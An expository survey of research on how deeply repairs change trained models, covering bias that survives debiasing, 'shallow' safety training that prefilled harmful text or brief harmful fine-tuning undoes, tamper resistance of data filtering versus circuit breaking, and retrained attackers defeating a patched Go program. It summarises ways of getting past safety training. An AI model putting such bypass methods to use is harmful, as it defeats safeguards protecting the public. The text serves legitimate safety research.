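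In the toxicity task, each repair failed on its own. The model tended to flag harmless comments that contained words such as "gay". Deleting every comment with such words from the fine-tuning data left the pattern almost unchanged, because RoBERTa had already learned associations with those words in pretraining. When Steed and colleagues skipped pretraining but kept the comments, the model learned similar associations from the fine-tuning data. The original pattern disappeared only when they removed both sources. An evaluator who removes one possible source and sees no improvement therefore can't conclude that this source is harmless.

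Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, had more success with models that classify photographs. In one task, the model had to detect bags under people's eyes, and only 20 percent of the fine-tuning photos with eye bags showed women. The model's rate of wrongly reporting eye bags was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising the women's share to 30 percent cut the gap to 27 points with no loss of accuracy, and raising it to 40 percent cut it to 5 points with a small loss.

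In another task, changing the fine-tuning data helped more than choosing a better base model. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned models on 128 photos to recognize household objects from around the world. A model pretrained on mostly Western images got 8.4 percent right, and one pretrained on more varied images got 13.1 percent. But raising the share of geographically diverse photos in the fine-tuning data from 10 to 20 percent increased the first model's accuracy to 21.7 percent. These were small experiments on single, well-defined biases, but an image labeling product has to handle many at once.

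By contrast, *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reported that biases in pretrained image models can persist even when the fine-tuning data doesn't contain them. Wang and Russakovsky suspect the biases persisted because those experiments froze some of the model's layers, so fine-tuning couldn't change those layers. A biased base model's influence also depends on the number of fine-tuning photos. It disappeared after about 512 photos when the task was to detect earrings, but only after about 4,096 for eye bags, which are harder to see.

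These results are compatible if fine-tuning can overwrite a bias only when it changes the relevant parameters and uses examples that contradict what the model learned before. Wang and Russakovsky trained every layer and directly weakened the link between gender and the label. Steed and colleagues also trained the whole model, but changing how often words appeared gave it no examples that contradicted the words' old associations. Failed debiasing is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer reports which parameters the training could change and what the model could learn from the new examples.

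### Recent evidence from base models and chatbots

Newer studies follow bias through all stages of training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of language models. They measured how often a model gives a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, than to a matching sentence calling them diligent. In OLMo 2 1B, most of this preference appeared in the first 7 percent of pretraining, and it changed little afterward, even during fine-tuning and RL.

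Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining. But they studied ordinary post-training, which isn't designed to equalize the probabilities of such sentences. Their experiments with pretraining data also give little reason to expect an easy fix there. They compared 25 models pretrained on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit reduced gender bias on both of their tests, but it raised racial bias on one and lowered it on the other. None of these mixtures was designed to remove stereotypes, so better-chosen data might still work.

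Political bias can instead come from post-training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models with their chatbot versions. They described conflicts between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference for or against China, while the chatbot favored China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction that Bladon and Bent associated with its developer's country. However, if either direction were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight.

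Bladon and Bent report that six of the seven base models were nearly neutral. One of the six, Mistral's, gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04 percent, so its apparent neutrality means little. The others answered in the right format, but Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have leanings that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Still, the Qwen result shows that post-training can add or expose a strong bias that the same test doesn't find in the base model.

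The two studies measured different things. A model can learn from ordinary text that certain words often occur together without consistently favoring one side in a dispute. To find where a bias comes from, an evaluator should run the same test on the base model and the finished product, and check that the test works on the base model. If the bias appears only after post-training, the developer can try changing that stage before paying for new pretraining.

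### Debiasing that satisfies only its own measure

A repair can also work according to the developer's measure of bias and leave the bias in another form. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, demonstrated this with embeddings of single words rather than whole documents. In embeddings trained on news articles, "nurse" was closer to "she" than to "he". A popular repair computed a gender direction $g$, based on the difference between words such as "he" and "she", and removed each neutral word's component along it:

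$$u' = u-(u\cdot g)\,g.$$

Afterwards $u'\cdot g=0$, so the standard measure found no gender bias in the word. But the similarity between two neutral words $u$ and $v$ changes only by the product of their gender components:

$$u'\cdot v' = u\cdot v-(u\cdot g)(v\cdot g).$$

If "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.6 and each has a gender component of 0.3, removing that component lowers their similarity only to 0.51, before any rescaling. "Nurse" stays close to other words that people associate with women.

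Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias and used a program to sort them into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the original bias of 99.9 percent of the words before the repair and 92.5 percent after it. A classifier trained on some of the repaired words also predicted the original bias of others with 89 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

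A more extensive repair, in which developers trained new embeddings from scratch with a changed objective, had the same weakness. They defined bias in nearly the same way, and the classifier still reached 97 percent accuracy. Redesigning a system doesn't help if the new design optimizes the wrong measure. These results show that the embeddings still contain the information that a product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, would need to discriminate, though they don't prove that it would.

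### Prejudice about dialect

Chatbots have shown a similar gap between what they say about a group and how they judge its members. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 language models texts in African American English and standard American English (*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, 2024, later published in Nature). Many pairs had the same meaning, such as one that began "I be so happy" in the first dialect and "I am so happy" in the second. The researchers asked the models what the speaker was like, without mentioning race.

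When GPT-4 was asked about African Americans directly, its strongest associations included "intelligent" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder cases, chose the death penalty for them more often.

Hofmann and colleagues found that training on human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people prefer, did not reduce the models' dialect prejudice. It made their explicit statements about African Americans more positive, which widened the gap between those statements and the prejudice that remained. The patch worked on questions that named the group but not on questions that only implied it. Misaligned behavior can likewise disappear from ordinary tests and remain in other contexts.

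Both pretraining and post-training may contribute to the bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents in major training datasets, partly because quality filters remove it. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, often give lower scores to text in the dialect. Training with such a reward model could make the bias worse.

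The prejudice also appears in somewhat newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate tweets on 12 traits. The tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, one in standard English and one in dialect. When the models rated each tweet separately, they generally gave the standard English version better scores, though most of the differences were small or moderate. Showing both versions together widened the gap, by an average of 52 percent for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for hiring, where a model may compare applicants directly. All three models date from 2024, so the results can't establish whether the leading models of late 2026 have the same problem.

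Naming the dialect in the prompt did not reliably reduce the bias and often increased it in side-by-side ratings. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier study, but Hofmann and colleagues had asked explicitly about African Americans. Kondapally and colleagues labeled the tweets by dialect and did not mention the writers' race. Post-training may have taught models to be careful when asked about African Americans without affecting how they respond to dialect labels.

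Kondapally and colleagues also tried a targeted patch, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to give each tweet in African American English the same scores it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between dialects shrank for about half of the traits, although the paper is inconsistent about which ones. In side-by-side ratings, it shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The training data contained only separate ratings, so the patch did not carry over to a closely related use. Whether adding side-by-side examples would fix that remains untested.

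## How deeply safety training changes a model

A patch can pass a developer's tests and still leave most of the old behavior in the model. Researchers measure how deeply a patch changes a model mainly by comparing the patched model with its earlier version, or by trying to train the old behavior back and counting the training steps this takes. If the behavior returns after a handful of steps, the patch probably suppressed it without removing it.

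The number of steps also matters in practice because developers keep fine-tuning their models, customers fine-tune them for their own purposes, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download.

### Wrappers

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, looked for suppressed abilities in models small enough to examine closely. They pretrained a small transformer on tasks that included counting the letter "a" in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some fine-tuning datasets, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could count "a" as before and add one.

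Fine-tuning seems to have given the model what Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, a small addition that covers the old ability without replacing it. The fine-tuned model did badly on the original task, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons, the network's individual computing units, restored the old ability and spoiled the new one. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, could still find the number of times "a" occurred. Wrappers were typical when each training step changed the parameters only slightly, as is common in fine-tuning. Larger steps changed the underlying computation when the data offered no shortcut.

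The researchers then retrained the models on the original task. Recovery took between 100 and 3,000 steps, depending on the setup. A control model that had only learned to count "b" needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Without such a control, relearning proves little, since almost any model can eventually learn to count a letter.

They repeated the test with models that write children's stories, which they had fine-tuned to stop using plot twists. Two of the fine-tuned models put twists in 12 percent of their stories, as did a control that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the two models had risen to 44 and 56 percent, and the control to 31 percent. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each is probably based on just 16 stories. The training error is better evidence. Within 300 steps, the fine-tuned models' error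 fell to a level the control never reached.

### The first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a chatbot's answers. They call this "shallow safety alignment" (here, "shallow safety training").

To measure it, they compared base models with their safety-trained versions one token at a time. Let $p_k(w)$ be the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token $w$ at position $k$ of an answer, and $q_k(w)$ the base model's probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at that position is

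$$D_k=\sum_w p_k(w)\,\ln\frac{p_k(w)}{q_k(w)}.$$

The KL divergence between the two models is zero if they make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ. Suppose only two openings are possible, "I cannot" and "Sure", and treat each as one token. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the safety-trained model gives them 0.98 and 0.02. The divergence is then $0.98\ln(0.98/0.3)+0.02\ln(0.02/0.7)$, or about 1.09. Now suppose that twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the base model is evenly split between two continuations and the safety-trained model is split 55 to 45. The divergence is then about 0.005, less than a two-hundredth of the first figure.

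Qi and colleagues compared versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with and without safety training. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, gave both versions of each model the same text up to each position, and measured how far their predictions for the next token diverged. In both models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens of the answer than later on, when the safety-trained version's predictions were close to those of the version without safety training.

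A model can pass an ordinary test if only the opening of its answers changes. On its own, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. The safety-trained version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* that all of this model's refusals to another 50 requests began with the same token, "I".

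The weakness appears whenever an answer gets past its opening without a refusal, whether through deliberate manipulation or an unlucky random choice of words. The safety-trained Llama model continued harmfully in 42 percent of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57 percent when given the first 40. Retraining on harmful examples also changed the opening tokens more than later ones. Six steps of this retraining raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

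Newer models have shown the same pattern. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, refused less than a quarter of the time when its response already began with 100 tokens of a harmful answer.

### Why training settles there

Qi and colleagues attribute shallowness mainly to missing examples. People who write model answers for fine-tuning don't start to explain how to build a bomb and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, once the model's own answers reliably open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is

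$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\,P(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can bring the product to zero through the first factor alone, even if the second stays at one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on what the base model can already do. When a model gives the correct next token probability $p$, training raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. If a refusal's first token has probability 0.05, that factor is 0.95. If a later token has probability 0.9 because it follows naturally from the refusal so far, the factor is 0.1. Training therefore corrects the opening most and leaves later positions nearly unchanged.

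Their proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token. Their measurements on two Llama models support a weaker assumption, that the probabilities rise sharply after the opening. They count probabilities around 0.5 as high for ordinary prose, but at 0.5 training still pushes on a token with half its maximum strength. The theory therefore explains why training changes the opening more than the rest, but not why it would leave the rest almost unchanged.

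*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the problem to how training adds up errors over a sequence. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive corrections from many positions, while those behind a later token receive corrections mainly from its own position. On this account, all common safety training methods, including reinforcement learning, have the problem.

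If safety training changes a model only shallowly because suitable examples are missing, a developer can supply them in a patch, but adding examples should help little if the training objective itself prevents deep changes.

### Training models to recover

Qi and colleagues tested the first possibility by fine-tuning the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training answer was an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, it began with 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. They also mixed in harmless requests, paired with the model's answers from before the fine-tuning, to preserve its other behavior.

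The divergence from the base model at later positions rose substantially, and harmful answers became rarer in every test:

| Harmful answers by Llama-2-7B-Chat (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already 5 tokens into harmful text | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Answer already 40 tokens into harmful text | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Automatically optimized prompts, two test sets | 36.5 and 65.6 | 18.4 and 19.0 |
| Unusual settings for choosing words, two test sets | 54.9 and 84.3 | 11.3 and 1.0 |

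The patch slightly reduced the model's general helpfulness, lowering its win rate against an older model from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. Since a few hundred examples had such a large effect, missing data was probably a major cause of the shallowness, and the usual training objective does not prevent deeper changes.

Zhang and colleagues independently tested recovery training, although they were promoting a rival method. In Gemma-2-9B, the training helped well beyond the 100 tokens it covered. With 500 tokens of harmful text in place, the patched model refused between 47 and 61 percent of the time on four test sets, while the original almost never did. But protection weakened as the harmful text grew longer, and the patch made no difference against one type of reworded prompt. The patch was also fragile, as 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the refusal rate at 100 tokens from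 90 to 10 percent.

The shallowness that Qi and colleagues originally measured could therefore be patched with little effort. The patched model refused at later positions in its responses, including on new requests, but those refusals were not durable.

Lyu and colleagues also question whether depth is the right target. They found that a model can turn to harmful content even after writing a long refusal, so lengthening the refusal is not enough. They propose training the model to recover from harmful text wherever it occurs, and an early version of this training improved resistance in their tests.

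### Protecting the opening

Developers can also accept that the opening matters most and guard it. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning objective so that later training can't easily alter the first five tokens. It multiplies the usual training signal at position $t$ by

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta_t\Delta_t}},\qquad \Delta_t=\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{new}}},$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities of the training example's token under the original safety-trained model and the model being fine-tuned. The two are equal at the start, so the weight is 1. Suppose training has made the token about 2.7 times as likely, so that $\Delta_t=-1$. At positions two to five, where $\beta_t$ is 2, the weight drops to 0.24 and further change slows. After position five, $\beta_t$ is 0.1 and the weight is still 0.95.

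After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent when the constraint was applied. The constraint also helped during harmless fine-tuning. Training the model to summarize conversations raised its rate of harmful answers to 23.4 percent without the constraint but only 3.2 percent with it, and the summaries were nearly as good. On school mathematics, the constraint reduced performance more, with accuracy of 37.4 percent instead of 41.7. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose the constraint on its customers, but not on someone who has downloaded the model.

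Zhang and colleagues propose a method that does not change the model's parameters. While the model writes, the system periodically copies the conversation and adds to the copy the marker that normally opens the model's turn. In safety training, refusals come right after this marker so often that inserting it can trigger one partway through an answer. The system can generate up to 20 tokens in the copy and look for a refusal, or it can use a probe to classify the model's internal state at the marker.

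With 500 tokens of harmful text in place, Gemma-2-9B refused 79 to 94 percent of the time with the first version, and the probe caught at least 99.7 percent of cases. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the probe still caught over 99 percent at 100 tokens. It wrongly flagged only 0.4 percent of harmless requests that contained alarming words. As in the letter-counting experiment, the model's internal state contained information that its output did not reflect. The probe uses this information, but it is effectively a filter that anyone running the model themselves can remove.

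*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies more on the opening of the response for safety. The model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, before replying. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision in the last turn of a conversation is right. The aim is to stop users from spreading a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

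On five sets of such conversations, the average share of safe answers rose from 59.9 to 90.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1 to 93.4 percent for Qwen3-8B. Without training, the new format alone raised it to 66.3 percent for Llama and 71.8 percent for Qwen. On one of the two tests of needless refusal, the rate rose from 30 to 54 percent for Llama and from 16 to 57 percent for Qwen. Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, but this increase in refusals would be a serious defect in most products.

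Ma and colleagues also found that the effects of this training are still concentrated near the start of the output. The divergence caused by RL builds up over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. Changing the decision turns a safe reply unsafe or an unsafe reply safe. The attacks in these tests followed fixed scripts, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed attackers who adapt to the defense.

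Other recent work aims to change the model's predictions throughout the answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) rewards models for reasoning about safety and reports that their divergence from the base model stays high throughout answers to safety prompts and low on general ones. That is the pattern one would want from a deep patch, but the divergence measures only how much the predictions changed, not whether they became safer or whether the change survives further training.

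### Never teaching the knowledge

All these methods are meant to control what a finished model does. To try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place, a developer can also leave the relevant text out of pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they filtered out documents related to biological threats.

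The strict filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. It removed between 8 and 10 percent of all documents, many of them harmless. A milder version applied a classifier to the flagged documents in the last phase of pretraining and restored about half of them. The two-stage procedure used less than 1 percent as much computation as training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

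The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to dangerous work but fairly harmless itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, while random guessing should score 25 percent, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

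The main patch compared with filtering was circuit breaking, which fine-tunes an unfiltered model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous text. Before any tampering, the two approaches worked about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better on the second format.

The difference appeared when the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the patched models did. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is strong evidence that the patched models had kept the knowledge, since they could hardly have learned it from unrelated articles.

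One attack altered the models' internal activity directly, without changing their parameters. On multiple-choice questions, a version of circuit breaking trained against such interference resisted the attack better than filtering did. The attack didn't work on filtered models in the second format, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it activated general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected against the attack better than filtering alone.

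Three hundred million tokens is also a small amount, less than a thousandth of the text used in pretraining, and the retraining took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time, since the dataset and questions they used cost over $200,000 to make.

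### What slow relearning proves

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the released models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and dispute that filtering explains the difference. A model's parameters can be rescaled so that it gives identical answers but learns at a different speed. After a rescaling that took little compute, the filtered model relearned much faster. Rescaling could also slow the unfiltered model's learning.

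| Accuracy after 293 steps of retraining (%) | Retraining material | New material |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may contribute little or nothing to tamper resistance, but their results on new material don't fully support this. Speeding up the filtered model only narrowed its gap with the unfiltered one from about 15 points to 6. Each figure averages three runs that varied by several points, and 293 steps is a short test compared with 10,000. Rescaling also doesn't readily explain why encyclopedia articles restored knowledge in the patched models but not in the filtered ones.

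The last row of the table is still a problem for anyone who relies on relearning speed, because it describes a model that had kept all its knowledge yet scored lower after retraining than one that had never been taught it. A developer could, even unintentionally, make a shallow patch look deep in the same way. Rosati and colleagues also prove the converse, that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in one step. An evaluator should therefore let testers choose among several ways of retraining and judge the patch by the fastest.

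In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models with between 113 million and 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their method removes medical documents from pretraining and, after every 50 ordinary steps, takes one step that makes the text of some removed documents less likely. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For this retraining, they used the fastest of the learning rates and schedules they tried.

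| Medical tokens needed (millions) | 113 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering out individual tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering out documents, then a patch | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering out documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 2.09 |

The patch, a standard method for removing knowledge after pretraining, added little to filtering at either size. Suppression during pretraining increased the retraining needed to restore the knowledge by a factor of about 3 in the smallest model and 20 in the largest. But before retraining, the patched 1-billion-parameter model did worse on medical questions than the suppressed one, so an evaluator who tested the models only at that point would have judged the patch more thorough.

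Retraining eventually undid every method, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the text used to pretrain the largest model. Filtering alone lasted for just 0.10 million tokens, compared with 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, but the two experiments measured recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, whereas answering the biology questions requires particular facts. Medicine is also a broad subject, so the text left after filtering probably taught the models a good deal of it. A claim of tamper resistance therefore needs to state what counts as recovery and how much retraining the testers tried.

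Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model per setting and used no truly hazardous material, so the advantage might not keep growing with model size. Suppression also somewhat weakened the model's abilities in biology, a neighboring subject. Because suppression changes both the data and the objective of pretraining, a developer can't apply it as a patch to a finished model.

### What filtering cannot do

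A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy with the right abstract from a biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no defense withstood retraining and supplied text together. If a product includes a search tool, its developer therefore has to control what the tool can retrieve as well as what the model learned. O'Brien and colleagues note that when dangerous text is easy to find, a model with a search tool may add little, since people could search for it themselves. They also see a benefit for companies that keep their models on their own servers, because these companies could give only vetted users access to a specialist database.

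Filtering also seems much less effective against harmful tendencies than against knowledge. Earlier researchers filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data and found that, after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues retrained some of these models and found no consistent gain in tamper resistance.

They suggest that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. Insulting someone or going along with a harmful request takes no such knowledge, and a model can pick up these tendencies from many kinds of text. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example can even cause misbehavior in unrelated areas. If this explanation is right, pretraining a new model on filtered data to reduce toxic language may be no more durable a fix than fine-tuning.

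## Testing a repaired system with new attacks and contexts

Retraining can show that a patched model still has its old behavior, but most people who use a product can't retrain it and can only change what they type or upload. To learn how a repair will hold up in ordinary use, testers keep the parameters fixed and look for inputs on which the repaired system still fails.

Developers have to test a system again after repairing it, using new attacks that can find what the patch missed. They build a patch from the failures they know about, so a test made of those failures mostly checks whether the system has learned them. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns a neural network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. An attacking program fooled the network in 91.2 percent of attempts, and further training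 of the network cut that to 16.2 percent. The researchers then trained a new attacker from scratch against the repaired network, and it found a weak point that the first attacker had never exploited.

According to *Position* (2025), security research has gone through many cycles of attack and defense, because most defenses respond to a specific attack and do little against other kinds. Language models follow the same pattern. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), attacks tailored to a hardened model generally succeeded more often than a fixed set of prompts, though the model resisted them much better than models with other defenses did.

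### A blind spot in Go programs

The board game Go allows a clean experiment because every game has a clear winner and the best programs play far better than any human. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one color form a group, which the opponent captures by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program improves on those suggestions by searching ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

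By 2023, researchers had discovered that KataGo misjudges groups that form a ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how a "cyclic" attack exploits this. The attacker places some stones, lets KataGo surround them with a ring of its own stones, and then encircles that ring. Any amateur would save the ring by capturing the stones trapped inside it, but KataGo keeps overestimating the ring's safety until the attacker captures the whole group.

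A program trained to attack KataGo this way beat a 2022 version in 97 percent of games at 4,096 visits, and in 72 percent at 10 million. The attacking program is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three possible repairs: extra training positions, repeated rounds of attack and defense, and a different architecture. They trained new attackers against each repaired program. The attackers played against a frozen copy of the program and could consult its network to predict its replies.

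### Training on known positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had begun the most obvious repair in December 2022. He had KataGo start 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions that contained rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This is a borderline patch, like continued pretraining of a language model, because it extends the original training with slightly different data.

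The repair reduced the original attacker's win rate to zero. Tseng and colleagues report that after retraining, the attacker reached a 92 percent win rate with only a slight variation on its old strategy. The retraining took 8 percent as much computation as the defense.

Attackers win less often when KataGo searches more, so versions are easiest to compare at a fixed 4,096 visits:

| KataGo version | Attacker | Games won by attacker (%) |
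|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original | 97 |
| May 2023 | Retrained against this version | 47 |
| December 2023 | Retrained against recent versions | 65 |
| May 2024 | Same attacker as in the row above | 3 |
| May 2024 | Retrained against this version | 75 |

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Wu added positions from the latest attacks to KataGo's training. The newly trained attacker still won three quarters of its games at this setting and 56 percent even at 65,536 visits. A tester who used only the December attacker would have concluded that the weakness was nearly gone.

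Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then has to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that move. This attacker won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. After Wu added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training, the same attacker won none of 200 games. If its true win rate were $p$, the probability of that result would be

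$$(1-p)^{200},$$

which is below 5 percent for any $p$ above about 1.5 percent. The repair therefore stopped this particular attacker almost completely. The 200 games provide no information about how well a retrained attacker would do.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

One round of training may leave gaps that further rounds would close. To test this, Tseng and colleagues, starting with the 2022 version of KataGo, trained it until it stopped improving against the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated the cycle. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18 percent of its practice games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

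After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. But the last attacker in the series, which it had not yet trained against, won 42 percent of games even at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5 percent of the computation that had gone into the repaired program. This attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 visits.

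The 5 percent figure understates how much computation the attack took relative to the repair, because about three quarters of the computation behind the repaired program was KataGo's ordinary training from before the repair. The new attacker used about a fifth as much computation as the nine rounds of repair. It won only 4 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, so the repair gave real protection against this attacker to anyone willing to wait for a longer search.

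That protection had a price in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the unrepaired KataGo beat the repaired one in 66 percent of games.

Repeated rounds may work better in other settings. In *GPT-Red* (2026), language models trained against a learned attacker improved fairly steadily on held-out tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. Held-out tests are easier to withstand than the attacks found by a new attacker trained against the finished model.

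### Changing the architecture

The attack also worked on several other Go programs, which suggested a common cause. As far as anyone knows, they all used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from neighboring points on the board. Wu had proposed that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that the method fails on larger groups.

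Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer had the same weakness. The original attacker, which had trained against a different architecture, won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer at 512 visits without retraining. A retrained attacker won 78 percent at 65,536 visits.

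So the weakness can occur without convolution, though convolution may contribute to it. Tseng and colleagues cite a hybrid of the two architectures that handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network but was still vulnerable. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. Their own transformer had received only a small fraction of KataGo's training.

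Because convolution is an unlikely explanation, they suspect self-play. A program that practices only against itself may never encounter some strategies, so it can learn a way of judging groups that works in its practice games but fails outside them. Wu gives an example in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview published in March 2026. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill. A player can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it; if the opponent holds at least two, the eye is false. But in a group that loops back on itself, eyes that fail this test can be real, because the stones are connected around the loop. Such loops are rare in self-play, so KataGo judges them by what it learned from ordinary groups.

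This explanation is plausible, but the transformer experiment didn't test it. Both programs learned by self-play and used deep neural networks, so the weakness could come from self-play, the networks, or the combination. A direct test would keep the network and change its training, for example by using a varied population of opponents. If that removed the weakness, we would have good reason to call the weakness built into self-play training.

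### KataGo since 2024

Wu has continued to add examples. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to correct blind spots and other misjudgments continued through 2025. In the interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but he described the issue as "still unsolved" from the standpoint of basic research. Rings can vary in size, the number and kind of eyes, and how they interact with other groups, so some combination that the training examples didn't cover will still cause a mistake.

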